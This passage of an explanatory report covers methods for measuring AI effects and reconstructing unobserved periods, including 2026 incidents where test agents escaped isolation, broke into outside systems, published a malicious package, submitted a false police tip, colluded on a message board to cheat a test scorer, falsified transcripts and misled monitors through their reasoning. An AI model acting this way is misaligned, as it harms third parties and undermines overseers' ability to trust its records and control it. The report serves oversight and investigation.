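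Besides chance, a change in patients, staff or workload over the same months could have contributed to the fall in detection. The study couldn't rule this out because it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. If detection had also fallen by 4 points at similar centres without AI, the tool would account for only 2 of the 6 points. The result is a good reason to test doctors' unaided skills regularly, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

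### How misrecorded use shrinks an estimate

All these comparisons require evaluators to know who used the AI system. Suppose half of 1,000 workers use an AI tool that saves each of them 60 minutes a week. A survey records everyone's time savings accurately but misclassifies 20% of users as non-users and 20% of non-users as users. The 500 recorded users then include 400 real users and save an average of 48 minutes. The 500 recorded non-users include 100 real users and save an average of 12 minutes. The measured difference is 36 minutes, only 60% of the true effect.

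If evaluators know how often the records are wrong, they can correct this by dividing by the difference in actual use between the recorded groups:

36 / (80% − 20%) = 60 minutes

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a paper from Google, tests a similar correction. It examines whether a better language model makes people use a product more, when advertising or the season might also explain a rise. A new version may be much better at programming but only slightly better at writing, so people who mostly write programs see a larger improvement than people who mostly write letters. The method compares such users within the same version, using their activity before the update to estimate each user's mix of tasks.

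On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true effect, errors in those estimates reduced the measured effect to between 81% and 88% of the true one. The correction divides the measured effect by the reliability of the usage data, which is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same users. With a reliability of 0.861, the corrected estimate was 1.017 times the true effect, with an interval from 0.915 to 1.109. Extending the period before the update from three to seven weeks raised the uncorrected estimate from 78% to 87% of the true effect, because more data showed more accurately what each person did.

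Measuring the task mix after the update recovered only 62% of the effect. An update that makes the system better at programming may lead people to program more, so the later task mix is partly a result of the update. The test used data built to suit the method, and the correction assumes that errors in recorded use are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption could fail in a real workplace if the people who gain most from a forbidden tool are the least willing to admit using it.

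### The dispute over young workers

The hardest current case is whether AI has reduced the number of jobs for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees through the payroll firm ADP. They rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divide them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment changed as follows:

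| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 1 − 89/110 = 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the researchers find no widespread loss of jobs. They state that the 19% is a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

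The main rival explanation is remote work. Beginners may learn less when nobody sits beside them, and many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs that people can do from home. To see how this could mislead, suppose hiring of young people changed like this:

| | Remote jobs | On-site jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | −12% | −2% |
| Not exposed | −10% | 0% |

AI exposure lowers hiring by only 2 percentage points in each column. But if 80% of exposed jobs and 20% of other jobs are remote, hiring falls by 10% in exposed jobs and 2% in the others. AI then appears to lower hiring by 8 points, four times its true effect.

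Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that earlier studies made this kind of mistake. They apply difference-in-differences to 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, they found that the decline in early-career hiring was more closely linked to remote work than to AI. The timing supports them. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released that November.

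Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Among firms they could follow since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced this gap only to 15.2 points, while adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9.1. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together reduced it to 8.0 points, with an interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3.

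That last result doesn't settle the matter, because two explanations fit the same data. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjustment correctly removes a false effect. Or AI may be replacing beginners because it does the work that graduates learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that trends in the exposed and less exposed occupations differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, which weakens the parallel-trends assumption. But they note that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022 and have fallen further behind since. Declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to carry out tasks rather than to help with them, a pattern that remote work alone wouldn't obviously produce.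 The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, so the 19% figure may not hold for the whole country.

Other evidence is just as mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that several studies have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in the US and UK. Temple University (2026) reports research by Joshua Mask in which new workers earned less in remote-friendly occupations but showed no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that youth unemployment started to rise before AI spread rapidly, and attributes part of graduates' difficulties to remote work.

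However, unemployment figures can't rule out an effect on particular jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

Danish records allow a more direct test because they can be linked to surveys of actual AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the two and found that average effects on earnings and working hours were close to zero. This is good evidence against large effects on most workers in Denmark, but it doesn't contradict the American data, which also show no widespread decline. Misreported use could hide a small effect but is unlikely to hide a large one.

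A sharper test would compare young people's jobs in firms that adopted AI with those in similar firms that didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this promising but warn that firms don't adopt AI at random and may act before they adopt it. A firm that plans to replace its beginners may stop hiring them months before it buys the software, and part of the effect would then look like a trend that began before AI was adopted.

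## How is an unobserved period reconstructed afterwards?

Investigators reconstruct an unobserved period by collecting the records that different parties kept at the time, putting the events in order and stating which gaps remain. They can't run an experiment, because the period is over. In 2026 several organisations had to do this after AI agents entered third parties' computer systems, often without the owners noticing. All these incidents happened while models were being tested or trained, not while customers were using them, but the systems the agents entered were real.

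### A search through 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the runs that went wrong, Claude's task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

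Six runs led to break-ins at three organisations. Four of them hit the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. In the fifth, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. In the sixth, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

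The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and started notifying the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

Spot checks would probably have missed all three incidents. By the earlier detection formula, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs involved. To reach 95%, a reviewer would have to sample about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. Even that sample would include a run from all three incidents only about 13% of the time, because two of them consisted of a single run. To find events this rare, the operator has to search every run, which in practice requires automation.

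### Why the first search missed a case

In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic found it only in August. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent for the July search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering files for METR, which was preparing an independent review.

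The January incident was missed because it wasn't in the list of cases, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Reading all 141,006 runs on the list would not have uncovered it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

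This is much better evidence than the July review, but finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the designers of this search already knew what the four looked like. Planted test cases, like those that auditors could add to usage records, would better measure the search's sensitivity.

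The phrase "similar or worse severity" also limits what the September statement ruled out. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later report in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to break into or interfere with US federal, state and local government sites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, had instructions to perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a police appeal about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip. These findings may not contradict the September statement, since Anthropic could reasonably regard them as less severe, but anyone who had read that statement as "nothing else happened" would have been wrong. The same caution applies to METR (2026), which reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking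 third parties.

The Philadelphia police already had a record of the tip, dated 18 July, which they had marked as spam. Nothing in the record showed that an AI model had written the tip, so the police could not have recognised the incident without Anthropic's transcript.

### From access to notification

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked a released model's usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. After another agency's site blocked its access to some data, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government's social services agency, and retrieved data that weren't public. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

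| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

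Apparently nobody knew about the access for roughly the first 54 days. OpenAI found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack, and then knew about it for 29 days before the agency did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises press reports and company statements, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's email to the agency went to a public inbox that the agency's security team checked once a day, and it took another week to reach the top of the government.

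These delays need different remedies. Australia's rapid review of the affair recommended mandatory incident reporting within fixed deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, and the government has accepted its recommendations. If OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours of its discovery, the agency would have heard after 56 days instead of 83. A reporting deadline could not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise points out that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows that something has happened.

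Faster detection has to come from monitoring during the run. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, that the company now watches models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this monitoring enabled the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. This is one favourable case, described by the company itself, but two days is much shorter than 83 days.

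The Medicare documents also show how little an affected organisation can establish on its own. By 15 September, the agency's staff had confirmed the vulnerability. This proved that the agent could have entered the way OpenAI described, but it did not establish what the agent took. OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Checking this requires comparing OpenAI's transcript with the portal's own logs, if those logs still exist.

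Late discovery therefore means lost evidence as well as uninformed people. An organisation that deletes its server logs after 90 days would have had one week left to save the relevant ones when OpenAI's email arrived. It would already have deleted the logs of a January break-in discovered in August.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to the most detailed outside reconstruction so far, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

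OpenAI had been running a security test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the test. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

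On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show how the attack worked but not what share of the agents joined it, because agents that read the board and did not join are less likely to be included. In August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen only by whether the agent had used the main message board. Some overlapped with the first set, so the total came to about 1,300.

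The investigators then checked how complete the data were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it, since many transcripts were missing small parts. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the dataset. The method is useful because it checks one record against another instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance that it had handed over everything. It can't detect agents that communicated only on other services, and the investigators know that some communication took place there.

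The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90 of them. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently successful alteration would be undetectable.

The message board poses a similar problem, because agents had gained administrator rights over the machines it ran on by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially changed the board before OpenAI copied it. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, when changing the board would have been easiest.

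Three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators describe the agents as often unreliable. They didn't notice some of the errors for a while, and they expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no case of it.

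The broad findings are probably sound, because the messages, the transcripts and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers all support them. Anecdotes about what an agent was trying to do are less reliable, because often no person read enough of the transcript to confirm them.

### Who set the limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Yet by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended or how competently the company had investigated it. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim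 extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred.

These terms give outsiders reason for suspicion, and so do the incentives METR describes. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It states that this influenced some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

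The investigators reply that they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions and that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also say that OpenAI gave them transcripts it attested were unredacted, and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had complained about. A company might refuse all access if it expected less favorable terms.

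This is a good answer to the charge that the report misdescribes the attack, but not to the objection about scope, because answering seven questions carefully doesn't settle the ones that OpenAI and the investigators left out. Although the report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved, it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's security is adequate.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. A later arrangement gives METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of their time keeping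 up with the documents, though he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

### An agent's explanation of itself

Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, which looks like a record of what the model believed at the time. Anthropic at first relied heavily on this reasoning, and in July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that interpretation, at least as a full explanation, and concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package to PyPI, had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real.

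Anthropic's description of the damage also changed between the two accounts. In July it reported that the four runs against one company had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

A model's reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer too. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. METR's investigators found at OpenAI that their analysis agents also often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing.

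Discarding the reasoning altogether would be a mistake. In the research model incident, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model's written reasoning identified it, and the actions alone did not reveal it. The safest approach is probably to review every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to have people examine the cases where the results differ.

Investigators can also replay an incident by restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes with altered evidence, and observing what it does. Anthropic's research model had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, which the company first cited as grounds for cautious optimism. In most replays the model continued the attack, so the real outcome may have been lucky.

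Investigators can also use replays to compare models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran a security test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project on GitHub. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Such figures describe what a model tends to do in a given situation, but they can't establish what it did during a period with no record.

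### Matching records that different people hold

An investigator should therefore begin with records that neither the AI system nor its operator could change. After the PyPI incident, for instance, the registry could confirm when the package appeared and disappeared, the security company could check its own server logs, and a network provider might have a record of the connections. Each source shows only part of what happened, but an agent that can alter its transcript usually can't alter all of these records.

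The next step is to align the times in the records. The Australian prime minister dated the Medicare access to 18 June, while the tabled documents give 19 June. Both are right, because the access took place between four and five in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still the evening of 18 June in universal time. At OpenAI, the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR's investigators estimated when each action took place and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions.

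Then the investigator compares the records event by event. Suppose a transcript shows an agent sending 40 requests to a hospital's server, and the hospital's log lists 46 from the same address in the same hour. The six extra requests may come from another agent, or part of the transcript may be missing. If the log lists only 34, either the hospital failed to record six requests or the transcript includes six that never happened. The investigator can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, but can use it to decide where to look.

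Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's investigators found that the agents in their transcripts lost access at that time. This match is stronger evidence for the date than a second statement from OpenAI would be, because Hugging Face kept its records separately and had no reason to protect OpenAI.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Operators can make their own records more credible by storing them in a tamper-evident log. The usual design relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The computer calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

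code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

If someone later changes or deletes entry 500, the codes from entry 500 onwards no longer match. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all of them, so the operator has to send the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. If a regulator receives one every hour, it can detect changes to anything older than an hour. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents to the regulator, so the method is compatible with privacy rules.

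If OpenAI had logged the message board in this way and stored the codes outside its own network, METR's investigators could have checked whether anyone changed old messages on 19 July. Instead, they had to judge how likely such changes were.

A tamper-evident log proves that an entry hasn't changed since the system recorded it, but not that the entry was true or that the system recorded everything. An agent that writes its own log can therefore make false entries or leave events out, so a separate program that the agent can't control should do the recording.

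### When the chain of observation breaks

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with interrupted observation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't keep an inspector beside every container of uranium, so its inspectors measure the material once, close the container with a seal that nobody can open without leaving traces, and often point a camera at it. If the seal is intact when they return and the recordings have no gaps, they can rely on the old measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal is broken or a camera has failed, the inspectors have to measure the material again.

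Iran's case shows the limits of that remedy. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the recordings of some cameras, and in June 2022 it required the removal of cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The IAEA later concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made. Inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran showed them, but Iran could have built others unobserved, so they had no reliable total to compare with their count.

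Enriched uranium is different because the inspectors had a recent figure. They estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The inspectors then lost access, and by November the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about this material too. If they could find and weigh all 440 kg, the gap in monitoring would matter much less. If they found only 400 kg, they would know that about 40 kg was still unaccounted for.

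The same distinction applies after a gap in monitoring an AI system. The operator can restore confidence in the system's present state by comparing its files with trusted copies, replacing passwords and rebuilding the servers. This corresponds to weighing the uranium again. But these steps can't show how many outside systems an agent entered during the gap, because there is no known total to compare against, just as there was none for the centrifuges.

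Suppose the benefits agency loses three days of its assistant's log. The assistant denied about 500 claims in those days, and each denial left a letter and a claimant's file. Even without the log, the agency can find out which denials were wrong by reopening all 500, which would take about 500 hours. But if the assistant also answered questions in a chat window, and a wrong answer led somebody not to apply, that person has no file. The agency can publish the dates and invite people to come forward. Its account of those three days should state how many denials it checked, how many it corrected, and that it doesn't know how many people didn't apply because of a wrong answer.

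## How are several imperfect sources combined?

Several imperfect sources can give a better estimate than any one of them, but only if evaluators know how the sources' errors are related. Agreement between sources is strong evidence if they could have gone wrong in different ways, but it adds little if they copied each other or miss the same things.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the benefits agency suspects that an update has made its assistant misread pension income. Before looking at any evidence, its evaluators put the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a caseworker, a charity and a local newspaper each report the fault. Say each report is four times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4:

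odds = 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

This is a probability of about 88%. But if the caseworker told the charity and the charity told the newspaper, there is only one independent report. The odds are then 4/9, a probability of about 31%.

Most sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. If the newspaper checked one claimant's letter before printing the charity's story, its article might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, which gives a probability of 40%. Reports are independent if, once we know whether the fault exists, one report doesn't make another more likely. Independent reports will still tend to agree when the fault exists.

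Shared errors can greatly reduce the information gained by combining sources. If the errors of k sources have an average correlation of ρ, the sources provide only as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is the formula that reduced 10,000 claims from 20 offices to about 910 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models from seven model families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

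All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their shared verdict was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible readings.

Models from different companies can still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority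 vote of the three leading models was slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% compared with 91.5%), because the weaker models' greater independence didn't make up for their lower accuracy.

Ignoring shared errors can also make noise look like a real difference. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted all votes on the same example as one.

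### Estimating what every list missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see how many in a later catch carry the mark.

Suppose a newspaper archive lists 60 incidents involving benefits assistants and a lawyers' association lists 40, with 12 on both lists. The archive contains 12 of the lawyers' 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 60/0.3 = 200. In general,

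estimated total = size of list A × size of list B / number on both lists

The lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, and both lists missed an estimated 112, for a total of 200. This estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. The margin of error for the total is 1.96 × √(60 × 40 × 48 × 28 / 12³), or about 85, where 48 and 28 are the numbers of incidents found on only one list. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 285.

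The calculation assumes that the archive is no more likely to contain the lawyers' incidents than any others. If the lawyers find their clients by reading the newspapers, the lists will overlap more than the calculation assumes. Suppose there are 200 incidents and 30 are on both lists. The formula then gives 60 × 40/30 = 80. Since the lists contain 70 different incidents, the evaluators would conclude that only 10 are missing, when the true number is 130.

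Lists can overlap too much even when nobody copies, because some incidents are easier to notice. Suppose there are 50 dramatic incidents and 300 quiet ones, and each list independently catches 80% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Each list then has 40 + 30 = 70 incidents, and 32 + 3 = 35 are on both. The formula gives 70 × 70/35 = 140 instead of 350. Applying it separately to each kind gives the right answers, 40 × 40/32 = 50 and 30 × 30/3 = 300, but evaluators have to know which incidents to group together.

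Other problems make the estimate too high. Lists that cover different countries overlap too little. Evaluators may also fail to recognise that two names refer to the same incident. Missing 3 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are poor candidates for this method. Mengesha and colleagues believe the two probably draw on many of the same sources, which would make the estimate too low. The monitor also splits some incidents into several entries. If evaluators failed to match these, the estimate would be too high, but nobody knows whether this error would be larger than the first.

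A merged collection can't be checked for completeness against the lists it was built from. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merged aviation records from 128 sources into 279,485 occurrences. Kolomiiets planned to estimate how many events were missing by comparing the collection with two worldwide compilations, but dropped the plan because both were already among its sources and the collection would have been compared partly with itself. Statistical models can allow for separate lists that influence each other, but they can't make a list independent of a collection that contains it. The same limitation applies to the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues merged from three databases.

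### Deaths in the central Mediterranean

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies the method to more varied lists. It uses records of 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. The records come from the Missing Migrants Project, run by the UN's International Organization for Migration, which also records who reported each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: international organisations, which had reported 72% of the incidents, the media (30%), charities and other non-governmental groups (17%), and governments (11%).

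Zens and Sigman expected these lists to be dependent, since journalists use government press releases. They assume that incidents fall into several hidden types, and that the lists are independent only within each type. Their model infers the types from which lists contain each incident and how many people died. One type might be large boats that capsize near busy shipping lanes, and another small dinghies lost off Libya.

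Suppose the four lists record one type of incident with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The probability that all four miss it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%, so for every 68 recorded incidents of that type there should be about 32 unrecorded ones. Adding up the types, Zens and Sigman estimate with 95% probability that there were 2,170 to 2,952 deadly incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The records therefore include 53–72% of the incidents and 62–81% of the deaths. The share of deaths is higher because smaller incidents are more likely to go unreported.

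When the analysis was repeated with three, four and five lists and four ways of dividing up the period, most results were within or very close to the original range, and the highest range for deaths extended to 45,075. A simpler model that treated the lists as independent usually gave estimates in the lower part of the range, as expected if the lists share sources.

One weakness is that a single team collected all the reports. If its staff recorded a UN report of an incident and didn't look for the newspaper article, the lists would overlap less in the data than in reality. Zens and Sigman expect this to make their estimate of unrecorded incidents too low, but in the two-list formula it makes the estimate too high. If three of the 12 shared incidents are missing from the archive and another three from the lawyers' list, the estimate rises from 200 to 57 × 37/6, or about 352. The direction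 of the error in their more complicated model isn't obvious, so it would be unwise to treat their range as cautious. The model also can't account for a type of incident that never appears on any list, such as a boat that sinks without survivors, wreckage or a call for help.

### Making one list random

Researchers can't verify from ordinary lists alone that the lists are independent, but they can ensure independence by drawing one list at random. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, did this for breast cancer patients in the US state of Georgia. Hospital reports that a patient's cancer had returned could be wrong or incomplete, so staff reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random from the registry.

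The benefits agency could do the same with its 5,000 monthly denials. Successful appeals have already identified 200 wrongful ones. Suppose reviewers check a random 10% of all denials and find 50 mistakes, of which 20 are already among the successful appeals and 30 are new. Then

estimated total = cases already identified + new cases in the sample / share sampled = 200 + 30/0.1 = 500

The margin of error is about 102, compared with 125 for the random review alone. The appeals reduce the margin because the agency has to estimate only the mistakes that appeals didn't uncover, and it doesn't matter that the people who appealed weren't typical.

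The random sample can also correct a list that contains false reports. Suppose a charity claims that 250 denials were wrongful. The random review includes 25 of these and confirms 20, or 80%, so about 200 of the 250 claims are probably right. The formula then uses 200 instead of 250.

This approach requires a complete list of cases to sample from. The agency has a file on every denial, but nobody has a complete list of the boats that leave Libya or of people's conversations with chatbots.

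### Checkers without an answer key

To correct for a reviewer's errors, evaluators need to know the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Latent class models estimate the error rates of several checkers from their pattern of agreement, even when nobody knows the right answers.

Suppose three reviewers judge the same claims. Each is right 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is sound, and they make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of claims. An evaluator who knows only the 82% can work backwards to the 90%. If two reviewers have different accuracies, a and b, then

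2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three reviewers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The full model has seven unknowns: each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and the true failure rate. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

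Two equally accurate reviewers who make independent errors on yes-or-no claims would agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or only 10%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines a related case in which one AI model grades each item several times. The paper rules out the false solution by assuming that the model accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. Majority voting needs a stronger assumption, that the model is usually right about both kinds. One small model accepted about 88% of the correct items and 79% of the incorrect ones, so its grades contain some information, but a majority vote would pass most of the incorrect items.

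Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose the three reviewers all use an outdated manual that gives the wrong answer for 15% of claims, and each follows it correctly 90% of the time. Any two reviewers still agree on 82% of claims, so the latent class model still estimates their accuracy at 90%. Their true accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. Reviewing more claims wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model is estimating how reliably the reviewers follow the manual rather than how often they are right.

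In Kohli's test, the panel of nine language models was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Neither Dawid-Skene, a standard latent class method, nor giving more weight to the more accurate models closed more than 11% of that gap.

Evaluators therefore still need some trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes the judges share. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates on one AI agent don't generally apply to another, because they can depend on the transcripts the judge reads. It recommends correcting the judge's results for an agent only if the trusted answers cover that agent, and otherwise reporting all the values that remain possible.

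### Chatbots and self-harm

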